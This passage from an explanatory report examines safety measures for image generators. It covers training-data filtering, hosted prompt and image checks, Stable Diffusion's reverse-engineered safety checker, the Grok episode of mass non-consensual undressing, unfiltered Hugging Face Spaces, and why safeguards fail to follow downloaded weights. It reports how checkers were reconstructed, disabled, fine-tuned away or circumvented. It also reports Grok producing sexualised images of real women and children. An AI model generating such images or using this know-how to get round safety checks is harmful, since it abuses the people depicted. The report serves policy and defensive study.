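"Unsafe" here covers nine categories, including hate, violence, nudity, weapons, self-harm and disasters. It does not cover CSAM or NCII as the law defines them, which the researchers did not and could not lawfully use, so none of these percentages measures how often a model produces abuse images.

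The training pictures were also unusual because they came from other image generators, FLUX and Midjourney. FLUX is made by Black Forest Labs, which employs Friedrich and supplied some of the computing power. The company filters its own data, so it benefits from evidence that filtering is effective and cheap. But the paper includes results that are awkward for any company relying on filtering, and the researchers released their models and annotations for research only.

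Unsafe output rose with the unsafe share of the data, steeply at first and then hardly at all. Friedrich and colleagues summarise the pattern with a curve, in which $p$ is the unsafe share of the training data and $q$ the unsafe share of the output, both in per cent:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

Unsafe output reaches half of its total rise when 1.2% of the training images are unsafe, which is the share in the original collection. Cutting the share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than one point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered it by four points. A filter that catches only half of the unsafe images in a badly contaminated dataset therefore reduces unsafe output very little.

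The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed with nearly eight million others, and 26.2% in a set of one million. When the unsafe share was fixed at 1.2%, training sets of eight million and one million images gave statistically indistinguishable results. The model trained on 100,000 images did worse, perhaps because such a small set lacks variety. In another run, with 0.6% unsafe images, training for twice as long showed the model each unsafe image twice as often, but the rate of unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

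Contaminated training data measurably increased unsafe output only on adversarial prompts, where the rate of unsafe images rose from 18.3% with no contamination to 29.2% with the most. On harmless prompts, every model produced between 0.5% and 1.5% unsafe images, whatever its training data. A company that tests a generator only on ordinary requests would not notice a difference between a clean dataset and a contaminated one. The headline percentages come from a test in which nine out of ten prompts are adversarial, so they greatly overstate how often an ordinary user would encounter unsafe images.

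Filtering reduced sexual images more than unsafe images overall. Removing the flagged images from the original collection cut nudity and sexual content from 7.7% to 5.1% of all output, or by about a third, while unsafe output as a whole fell by a fifth. Weapons made up over a third of the unsafe training images but contributed little to the increase, and hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with contamination. Friedrich and colleagues think that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, but that humiliation depends more on the context of a scene.

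The four judges' estimates of the fully filtered model's unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, but all four rated it lower than that of the models trained on 1.2% and 5% unsafe images. The results also varied with the random starting point of training. Friedrich and colleagues trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each from different starting points, and the averages were 17.7% and 21.8%, again about four points apart. Individual 0% models averaged between 14.5% and 19.3%. The published grids of these runs repeat their first row as their first column, presumably by mistake, so the exact spread may be wrong.

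### The unsafe images that remain

A model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe ones in a sixth of test cases. The filter might have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter dataset, keeping an image only if all four classifiers passed it. This removed 14.7% of the images previously counted as clean, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. Part of that drop may be due to chance, given how much results varied randomly between models trained without flagged images.

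| Training data with no flagged images | Text encoder | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images, one classifier | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
| Generated images, all four classifiers | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| Real photographs, one classifier | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| Generated images, one classifier | CLIP | 14.7% |
| Generated images, one classifier | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

Training on real photographs gave worse results. However, Friedrich and colleagues used real photographs only for a model with 0% contamination, so they showed the rise with contamination only for models trained on generated pictures.

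The text encoder accounts for some of the remainder. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content, lowered the rate to 9.6%. With SafeCLIP and unfiltered data, the rate was 13.0%, so the encoder and the filter each contributed to the reduction. Developers have to choose the encoder early because they cannot easily replace it once training has begun.

Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the unsafe output that remains after filtering to compositional generalisation, in which the model assembles unsafe pictures from safe parts. They reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others and did not observe it directly, but it fits the experiments with shapes and faces. Size was not the cause, since a model three times larger gave almost the same results (16.3%, compared with 16.6%).

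The remainder is also a matter of repetition. When Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of the prompts 16 times each on the fully filtered model, 57% never produced an unsafe image, 2% always did, and about 40% did so on some attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Creţu and colleagues measure how much work a filter creates for an abuser by the number of attempts needed to succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an abuser needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. A filter that halves the success rate to 5% raises this to 45 attempts. An operator may notice that many suspicious requests from one account, but only if the model is hosted.

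### What filtering costs in quality

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering hardly affected image quality. The fully filtered model had a Fréchet inception distance of 28.1, compared with 27.9 for the unfiltered one. This standard score compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. There was also little change in measures of how well pictures matched their captions and how much people would like them.

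In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that filtering the training data made an image generator clearly worse. They treated 131 dog-related categories of a well-known image collection as safe and the other 869, such as garbage trucks, as unsafe. On a score where lower is better, a model trained only on the safe categories got 10.72, while one trained on everything got 7.92. They argue that unsafe pictures also contain harmless information about light, materials and composition, which the filter removes.

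The two findings are compatible, since Friedrich and colleagues discarded 1.2% of their images and Sundara Rajan and colleagues discarded most of theirs. A narrow filter does little damage, but a broad one can weaken unrelated abilities. OpenAI had not removed orange triangles or recycling symbols from GLIDE's training data, but the filtered model was worse at drawing both, probably because its dataset was smaller.

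Sundara Rajan and colleagues propose training on everything but keeping the forbidden knowledge in a separate, removable part of the network. They split each caption, so that "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle" for the removable part and "a dark object resting on sand" for the part that stays. After training, the developer detaches the removable part. The resulting model scored 8.35, close to the score of the model trained on everything, and a classifier almost never found the forbidden objects in its pictures. If the developer published only the remaining weights, every copy would have the protection. But the method requires training on the forbidden images, which rules it out for CSAM.

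### Later training on safe images

Developers usually fine-tune a generator between its main training and its release, often on a small set of especially attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 images that the four classifiers had all judged safe. Unsafe output rose in every model. The fully filtered model went from 16.6% to 25.3%, and this 8.7-point increase was the largest among the models trained on full-size datasets.

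It was still the safest of the seven, but its lead over the model trained on the original collection shrank from 4 points to 1.3. In a shorter run, the version with SafeCLIP rose by a similar amount, from 9.2% to 18.6%, and so kept its advantage over the standard encoder. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on attractive pictures makes a model more capable and realistic in general, including when it produces the kinds of unsafe images it could already make.

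## Restricting what a hosted generator will produce

Even a generator trained on carefully filtered images produces some unsafe pictures. A company that runs its generator as a service can also try to stop them, mostly through output restrictions, which are rules or programs outside the weights that block requests, images or users.

### One request on its way through a service

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image generator to change her clothes. Putting her in a winter coat would be harmless, but undressing her would create non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

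A user first needs an account. The operator can ask for a verified email address or a payment card, and the user has to accept terms of use that forbid sexual images of real people. The terms alone don't stop anyone, but they give the operator grounds to act later. The operator can also set a rate limit, which caps how many requests a user may send in a given time. OpenAI's developer documentation, *DALL·E 2*, gives fair and reliable access as the reason for rate limits, but they also slow down anyone who keeps retrying a blocked request.

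The prompt filter comes next and checks the request before the generator starts. The simplest kind, a blocklist of forbidden words and names, is fast but misses requests that express the same thing in other words. A classifier scores the whole text instead. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used both, and also had ChatGPT, its chatbot, rewrite requests before they reached the generator, which removed the names of public figures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version in which a language model compares the request with the company's policy, and other checks examine the uploaded picture and the text together. The colleague's case needs this combined check because neither a photograph of a clothed woman nor a request for different clothes is suspicious alone.

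The model itself may then refuse. Early diffusion models could not, since they turn any text into some picture, but a language model that passes requests to the generator can be trained to decline a request or offer something harmless instead. Refusals are not strictly output restrictions, because they are part of the model's weights. With DALL·E 3, though, ChatGPT did the refusing, so the refusals were not in the image generator's weights.

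If the generator does make a picture, an image checker inspects it before the user sees it. The checker should block a picture of the colleague undressed.

Finally, the service can log the request, the result and the account. One blocked request may be a misunderstanding, but forty from the same person are probably deliberate. Software and human reviewers search the logs for such patterns, and the operator can suspend the account, report a crime or sue the user. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued a man who had used its chatbot to make sexualised images of adults and children.

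### DALL·E 2 in 2022

When OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it had most of these controls in place and had also filtered the training data. It first gave access to a limited number of trusted users. The controls Kamachee and colleagues list are email verification, a statement of intended use, a prompt filter for explicit requests and celebrity names, and a filter for finished images. OpenAI's product page, *DALL·E 2*, describes a content policy against violent, adult and political images, with both automated and human monitoring.

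*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that users had made more than three million images by 18 May. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. Even if users had downloaded or shared all three million images, these rates would give no more than 1,500 flagged images and about 450 confirmed violations.

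These numbers are low partly because the users were a small, selected group who knew the company was watching. They also leave out violations the systems missed. About seven in ten flagged images broke no rule, so automatic suspension would have punished many innocent users.

OpenAI then admitted up to 1,000 people a week and adjusted the controls as it went. In May it was still asking users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces. By July, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it was rejecting both uploads that contained realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures.

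Researchers later got DALL·E 2 to produce some sexual images. But Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people at scale, while derivatives of Stable Diffusion, which was released four months after DALL·E 2, became effective tools for doing so. The comparison suggests that hosted controls help, although the two models also differed in their training data. OpenAI has since shut DALL·E 2 down.

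### How Stable Diffusion's safety checker works

Stable Diffusion also came with an image checker, which people who run their own copies can leave out. The developers did not document how it worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed it from the published code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

1. The generator makes a picture.
2. CLIP, the network that OpenAI also used in its data filters, turns the picture into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
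3. The checker compares this vector with 17 stored vectors, each of which represents a prohibited concept. The comparison works because CLIP learned to give a picture and a matching description similar vectors.
4. Each concept has its own threshold. If the picture's similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a picture $x$ and a concept $c$, it is

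$$\cos(x,c)=\frac{x\cdot c}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

where $x\cdot c$ means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results, and $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of $x$. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example with invented values. Let concept A be (3, 4) with a threshold of 0.90, and concept B be (0, 1) with a threshold of 0.95. A beach photograph has the vector (12, 5), and an explicit picture has (5, 12). The similarity of the beach photograph to concept A is

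$$\frac{12\times3+5\times4}{13\times5}=\frac{56}{65}\approx0.86$$

| Picture | Similarity to A (limit 0.90) | Similarity to B (limit 0.95) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach photograph | 0.86 | 0.38 | Passes |
| Explicit picture | 0.97 | 0.92 | Blocked |

The explicit picture is within the limit for concept B, but one match is enough to block it.

The checker is stricter with pictures of children. It holds three more vectors for depictions of children, and when a picture is close to one of them, the checker lowers the thresholds for the 17 prohibited concepts. If the beach photograph showed a child and the thresholds fell by 0.05, its score of 0.86 would exceed the new limit of 0.85. The checker would then block an innocent holiday picture because it is more cautious where a mistake would do the most harm.

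The developers had published the vectors but not the words they represented, to spare users the explicit vocabulary. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through CLIP and looked for matches, recovering 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. The checker therefore did not screen for violence or gore, even in pictures of children. Some sexual images also got past it.

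The checker also blocked some harmless images. When Rando and colleagues asked for harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. The test was very small, but it shows how a checker can inherit a strange association from the network it relies on.

Rando and colleagues think that careful selection of the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter, though they did not test this. They also note that the developers added the checker only three days before the public release, so its faults may reflect haste more than the limits of checkers in general.

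### What an operator gains

An operator can change a blocklist or a threshold within hours. A developer would have to retrain the model or edit its weights to change what it learned from its training data.

A country may also prohibit an image that its neighbour allows. A hosted service can block that image in the first country and permit it in the second while using the same model weights in both.

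Operators discover problems they did not foresee once people use their generators. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI reviewed more than 100,000 requests and found about 3,500 images of public figures, some of whom the user had not named. It then expanded its blocklist, made ChatGPT refuse more requests, and added a checker that removed such images after generation.

A host can improve its checker without changing the generator. OpenAI's early checker for sexual images relied on unreliable labels and often missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI cleaned up the labels, created training examples of such pictures and had the checker examine several parts of each image. The improved checker detected 50 of 64 difficult images, up from one. On another test, the false alarm rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while the detection rate stayed at about 88%.

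Output restrictions leave the generator's lawful abilities intact, whereas broad filtering of the training data can weaken abilities unrelated to the harmful content. An operator could offer the same model to a school with strict output filters and to a medical publisher with looser ones.

### What still gets through

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports separate results for each of its safety layers, tested with prompts designed to produce prohibited images. It covers the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request first and has been trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

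| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited images among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The percentages in the last four rows are shares of the prohibited images. The model generated far fewer prohibited images in thinking mode, but the checks missed a larger share of them, presumably because the requests that still produced them were subtler. So in both modes, slightly under 1% of all images were prohibited and would have reached the user.

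A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses. If the two checks in standard mode had failed independently, about 2.9% of the prohibited images (12.7% of 22.8%) would have passed both. The actual figure was 3.9%, which suggests that the checks share some weaknesses.

OpenAI reported that by September, hostile prompts led to a prohibited image 1.09% of the time with the main model, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor on the same test. The difference was not statistically significant. For sexual content the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, but these percentages are consistent with a drop from four failures to one in a set of just 193 prompts.

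The service depends most on blocking in the sexual category, where blocks stopped 89.1% of prompts, compared with 21.9% of prompts across all categories. OpenAI does not report what the model would have generated without the blocks.

If every attempt had the same 1.09% chance of success, an abuser would need about 210 attempts for a 90% chance of getting at least one prohibited image, though a skilled abuser would need fewer. OpenAI ran these tests itself and scored the results with its own automated grader. In October 2026, researchers still got prohibited images from current OpenAI and Google models.

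More accurate classifiers would not solve every problem, because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the same kind of synthetic nude can be artistic self-expression or abuse, depending on whether the person shown agreed to it. They also describe abuse without nudity, such as images that remove a woman's hijab, which a nudity checker would pass. A service can avoid part of this problem by refusing all revealing edits of real people, but it would then also refuse some edits that the person wanted.

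All these controls also depend on an operator that wants to use them.

### Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on the social network X. Users can ask the account to alter a photograph, and it posts the result where anyone can see it. In late December 2025, soon after the launch of a new editing feature, people began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok had a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, and simple requests were enough, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

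On 31 December Musk, who also owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

There are two main estimates of how many were sexual. Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that detected women and another that classified images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of the posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and included men and children. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies a total of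 about three million.

The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, and the Center used this to estimate a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The Center counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as well as sexual poses, so its "sexualised" category is much broader than the legal definitions of CSAM and NCII. Many of the images may have been lawful, but even a small fraction of three million would be a large number of abusive images.

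On 8 January, X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also blocked the generation of such images where they are illegal.

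Conger and colleagues found that after the new rules, the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rules did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

In June, the magazine *WIRED* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American congresswoman on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some became unavailable after the magazine asked about them. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that users had learned to get around the restrictions. It also reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had taken the preliminary view that xAI might have broken privacy law by failing to build in adequate protection from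 the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the later restrictions worked.

Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of deliberately giving Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. X responded with a long statement about protecting children. If the states are right, the company chose weak restrictions, so Grok is poor evidence of what a determined operator could achieve. The *WIRED* findings do not settle this either, since a few dozen examples show that the restrictions failed but not how often.

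xAI's late restrictions were incomplete, but the company kept the power to correct them. When X put image creation behind a paywall, the change applied to everyone who used the account, whether they liked it or not. xAI could have extended the January rules to its app and website in the same way, and it still can.

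## Why restrictions do not follow the weights

X could change the rules for every user of the Grok account at once, but a developer cannot do that for a model that people have downloaded. The argument has four premises.

1. A restriction outside the weights works only if the person running the copy runs the restriction too.
2. The weights work without it.
3. Anyone who has the file can pass it on, and the developer can neither see nor recall the copies.
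4. One unrestricted copy can supply everyone who looks for it.

Therefore, a restriction that a developer adds later binds only the people who stay with the restricted version.

Suppose a developer releases a generator in March with a weak safety checker and publishes a much better checker in June. On the developer's own service, the new checker applies to every request from that day. Someone who downloaded the model in March gets the new checker only if they hear about it and choose to install it. Someone who downloads the model in July gets the new checker in the package but can run the model without it.

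The first two premises concern people who already have the file. Alone, they show only that a later rule doesn't reach early downloaders, who might be few. The other two extend the problem to people who start looking for the file after the rule is in place. The conclusion doesn't establish how many people stay with the restricted version. If nearly everyone does, a late restriction could prevent most misuse even though the argument is sound.

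### Who decides whether a filter runs

Many people keep default settings, which is a fair objection to the first premise. Someone who uses a generator to make birthday cards has no reason to remove a checker that came with the software. But a default checker does not stop a determined abuser, and keeping the default settings does not help if the software people use comes without a checker.

An audit of Hugging Face by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), who work for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, which investigates technology companies, suggests that this is common. Their paper, *Unmoderated by Design*, examined the site's "Spaces", free demonstration pages where visitors run a model in their browser. Whoever creates a Space writes the program that loads the model, and so decides whether a filter runs for visitors.

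On 25 June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They had a language model search the source code of those that produce images or video for any check on inputs or outputs. Senator Margaret Hassan puts the number of Spaces reviewed at nearly 500 in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3%, or about 15 Spaces, checked the finished pictures, and none checked the request or the uploaded image. Most of those that did check used Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which has been free and public since 2022.

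A missing filter would matter less if the models themselves could not produce the images, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one undisguised request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Nine models is a small sample, but visitors are more likely to open these Spaces than lower-ranked ones.

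Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people wanted from such tools. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages.

| Requests in the monitored Spaces | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
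| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people users tried to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of requests concerned someone recognisable, such as a celebrity. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the others were real and how many were AI-generated.

These shares are less certain than they look. A language model classified the requests, and Bouchaud and Semenzin checked some of its answers by hand but give no error rate. They recorded no accounts or internet addresses, which protected the visitors but means we cannot know how many people sent the requests. Every request failed, so some visitors probably reworded theirs and tried again. Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. That is doubtful, because people ChatGPT has turned away may look for new, unfiltered tools and would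 then be overrepresented among the visitors. A follow-up note by Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, also puts the share of queries about children at up to 4.5%, while the report's percentages imply 4.9%.

The finding about filters is more reliable. The review covered only public Spaces, and the language model used to check their code may have missed some filters, especially those that run on an outside service. But even if it missed two filters for every one it found, more than 90% of the Spaces would have had none.

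### Hugging Face's reply

According to Hassan's letter, which relies on reporting by the magazine *WIRED*, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked the company to explain the technical obstacle by 20 August. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities.

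The technical objection has some merit, because every Space is a program written by its author, and a general filter would have to work out where each program receives the request and returns the picture. Bouchaud and Faddoul answer that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time used the same software framework, which lets another program send them requests automatically. They built a system that submits a test picture to a Space, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the original. It found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures.

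This method tests tools, whereas Hugging Face was talking about filtering every request, so the company's claim could be true and the criticism still be fair. Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the test depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold for how similar two faces must be, and that it would miss a sexual image of a celebrity made without an uploaded photograph.

Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces than a developer has over a model on a stranger's laptop. Spaces run on the company's platform, so it can remove one or require a filter. Visitors to that Space would have no way around the change, but they could still download the same weights and run them at home.

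### Protection inside the weights

The checker runs only after the generator has finished the picture, so the weights work without it. Kamachee and colleagues describe the checker released with Stable Diffusion as trivial for downloaders to disable.

A developer can avoid much of this weakness by building the protection into the weights before release. This can be done by filtering the training data or, after training, by fine-tuning or concept erasure, which changes the model so that it no longer draws a chosen thing. The argument about copies therefore does not apply to every safeguard.

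If a developer erases a concept from a model in June, the change does not reach copies downloaded in March. Users can also undo safeguards built into the weights. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of image models advertised for harmful purposes, found that some makers had circumvented safeguards in the models they started from.

Data filtering is attractive because its effects are permanent, but this also makes filtering mistakes permanent. If a developer discovered a bias like the one in OpenAI's DALL·E 2 filters only after publishing the weights, it could correct the next version, but existing copies would still have the bias. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on data that had been filtered too little, and cleaning the dataset later does not change what those versions learned.

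In practice, the mistake of filtering too little probably lasts longer than the mistake of filtering too much. Someone who finds a model too restricted has a reason to fine-tune it and add what is missing, but someone who benefits from a gap in the filter has no reason to close it. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has more reason to filter strictly than one who will keep running the model itself.

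### How files spread

A developer who wanted every copy back would need nearly perfect cooperation. If a model has $n$ downloads, and each independently has probability $q$ of leading someone to share the file, the chance that at least one person shares it is $1-(1-q)^n$, the same formula as for repeated attempts at an unsafe image.

One of the small FLUX.2 klein models had 229,349 downloads in a month. If one download in 100,000 led to someone sharing the file, the chance of at least one person sharing it would be about 90%. At one in 10,000, sharing would be practically certain, and about 23 downloads would lead to it. Automated systems account for some downloads, but one willing person is enough to make the file available to others.

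To measure how far harmful models had spread, Wang and colleagues searched eight large platforms for image models and adapters published between October 2022 and May 2026. They found 23,947 whose makers advertised them for something that at least one platform prohibits or restricts. About 41% had copies on more than one platform, and about 12% remained accessible through an archive after the platform where they first appeared banned them.

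"Harmful" is a broad category that includes lawful pornography and copyright infringement. Wang and colleagues also counted each version and each platform's copy separately, and used a language model to classify the descriptions. The narrower categories are still large, with 1,105 entries advertising sexual content involving minors and 935 advertising the likenesses of real people.

Wang and colleagues attribute the 41% to the platforms themselves, which duplicate one another's catalogues. Some makers of harmful models object to this copying and try to stop others from re-uploading their work. Like the companies whose models they modified, they cannot control a file once other people have it.

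### Licences and takedown requests

Licences and takedown requests give developers and victims some recourse against copying, but they work better on companies than on anonymous users. A licence is the developer's permission to use the weights, usually with conditions. Anyone who has a copy is supposed to obey those conditions, even if they got it third-hand. To enforce them, the developer has to learn that someone broke them, identify that person and decide they are worth suing. If someone makes a prohibited image at home and never shares it, the developer will probably never find out. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model.

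A business that builds a photo editor on the same weights is much easier to reach because it has an address, customers and money to lose. If the licence requires filters or human review, as it does for the larger FLUX.2 klein models, the business has good reason to comply. One licence clause can then put a filter between the model and millions of people who never handle the weights. The permissive licence for the smaller models gives the developer no such means of making a business include filters.

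Laws also reach companies more easily. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual sexual images or that lack reasonable safeguards against them. The ban was to apply from 2 December, but the EU's member states still had to formally adopt it when Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote.

Takedown requests can have a large effect on the companies that store models. In May 2025, under pressure from the firms that process its card payments, Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. But that pressure could not remove the files from people who already had them. Users organised to save the models before and after the deadline, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that July that more than 5,000, about a tenth of the number deleted, had reappeared on Hugging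 Face under generic names that hid their purpose. The others may have survived elsewhere or disappeared.

A platform can try to stop re-uploads by comparing files instead of names. Civitai identifies each model by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. An exact copy has the same fingerprint even if renamed, so platforms could share lists of banned files, though this would catch only exact copies.

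The platform also has to be willing to remove models. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in its policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes how Hugging Face removed some adapters for making sexual images of celebrities after journalists reported hundreds of them. A year later, it still hosted many others, including more than a dozen from one user that targeted people in politics. The United States had no ban on distributing such tools, and Britain had passed one that was not yet in force.

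Pressure on companies may also move activity elsewhere instead of ending it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined forums around the time of the 2025 changes, which included a new American law against non-consensual sexual images, the closure of a large deepfake site and Civitai's new rules. People moved between sites, and overall activity showed no sign of slowing. These events came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, and forum posts are an indirect measure of how many people use a model. Still, the result suggests that a takedown can reduce activity on one platform much more than it reduces the total.

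### From one copy to many users

A copied file is identical to the original and can be copied again without limit, so one unrestricted copy can in principle supply everyone. But people also have to find the file and get it to work, and many will not manage both.

An ordinary search for a celebrity's name would not have found the models that reappeared on Hugging Face under generic names. Wang and colleagues' figures also suggest that people mostly use prominent sites and models. Civitai and the archive accounted for 79% of the models they identified, and 12 models had more than a million downloads each. If the popular sites stopped listing a model, some of its users would probably give up, though these figures cannot show how many.

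The difficulty of running a model gives victims only limited protection, because people who cannot run one can ask someone who can. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers 41 days in early 2026 on an anonymous message board where some users post photographs and others turn them into sexual images. The researchers identified 24,105 images and videos, and found that a small group of active producers sustained the exchange. The most prolific producer made 780, about 3% of the total. More than half of the items showed people who were not celebrities. The total is approximate because the researchers treated nearly all the videos as abusive after checking only 200.

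The board changes how the fourth premise should be read, because not everyone who wants such images needs the file. Someone who never downloads a model, and could not install one, can still get these images if one person who has the file will fill their requests.

Packaged software also makes these models much easier to use. Ding and Suresh (*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, 2025) counted nearly 200 programs that let people with no technical skill make sexual images of others within minutes. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 software projects that included at least one of the harmful models they had identified, and two companies that offered 3,930 of the models online. Anyone who offers such a service to the public has to be findable, and so is more exposed to the law than someone with a copy of a model on a laptop.

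Some people who ask for images also want to learn to make them. On the forum studied in *It Takes a Forum* (2026), 75% of requests for resources sought tools for generating images independently. Mentions of such resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, after Civitai removed its models of real people in May. The authors suggest that sharing may have moved to the forum, but the rise came two months after the removal and may have other causes.

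The fourth premise is therefore true about what a copy makes possible. But the number of people who obtain abusive images depends on how easily they can find a model, a program or a willing producer, and a developer or platform can influence that even when it cannot remove every copy.

### Six safeguards compared

These objections show that safeguards fail in different ways. The table compares six safeguards. "Survives copying" means the safeguard still works when a stranger runs the weights on their own computer, and "survives fine-tuning" means it still works after someone trains the model further.

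| Safeguard | Works on a hosted model? | Survives copying? | Survives fine-tuning? | Can the developer correct it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Yes | Yes | Not reliably, since new training can add what the filter removed | Only in a new version |
| Concept erasure | Yes | Yes | Not reliably, since new training can restore the concept | Only in a new version |
| Bundled checker | Yes | Only if the new user runs it | Yes, if someone still runs it | Yes on a service; elsewhere only if users update |
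| Provenance mark added by software | Yes | Only if the new user runs that software | Yes, if someone still runs that software | Yes on a service; elsewhere only if users update |
| Licence | Yes, alongside the terms of use | On paper | On paper, if its terms cover derivative models | Mostly for new versions |
| Service controls, such as closing accounts | Yes | No | Only if the operator also runs the fine-tuned model | Yes, for every user |

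Safeguards that survive copying are in the model file, so the developer cannot correct them in copies it no longer controls. Other safeguards are easy to correct because they depend on the developer's continuing control, but for the same reason they do not apply to copies. A hosted model can have both kinds, which is its main advantage for safety. An open-weight model has to rely on the safeguards in the file, so the developer has to get them right before release.

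Fine-tuning the generator does not affect the checker or the provenance mark, because separate programs handle them. However, anyone willing to retrain a model for abuse can also leave those programs out. A watermark trained into the image decoder is harder to leave out, but the developer cannot correct it in existing copies.

### Releasing a model in stages

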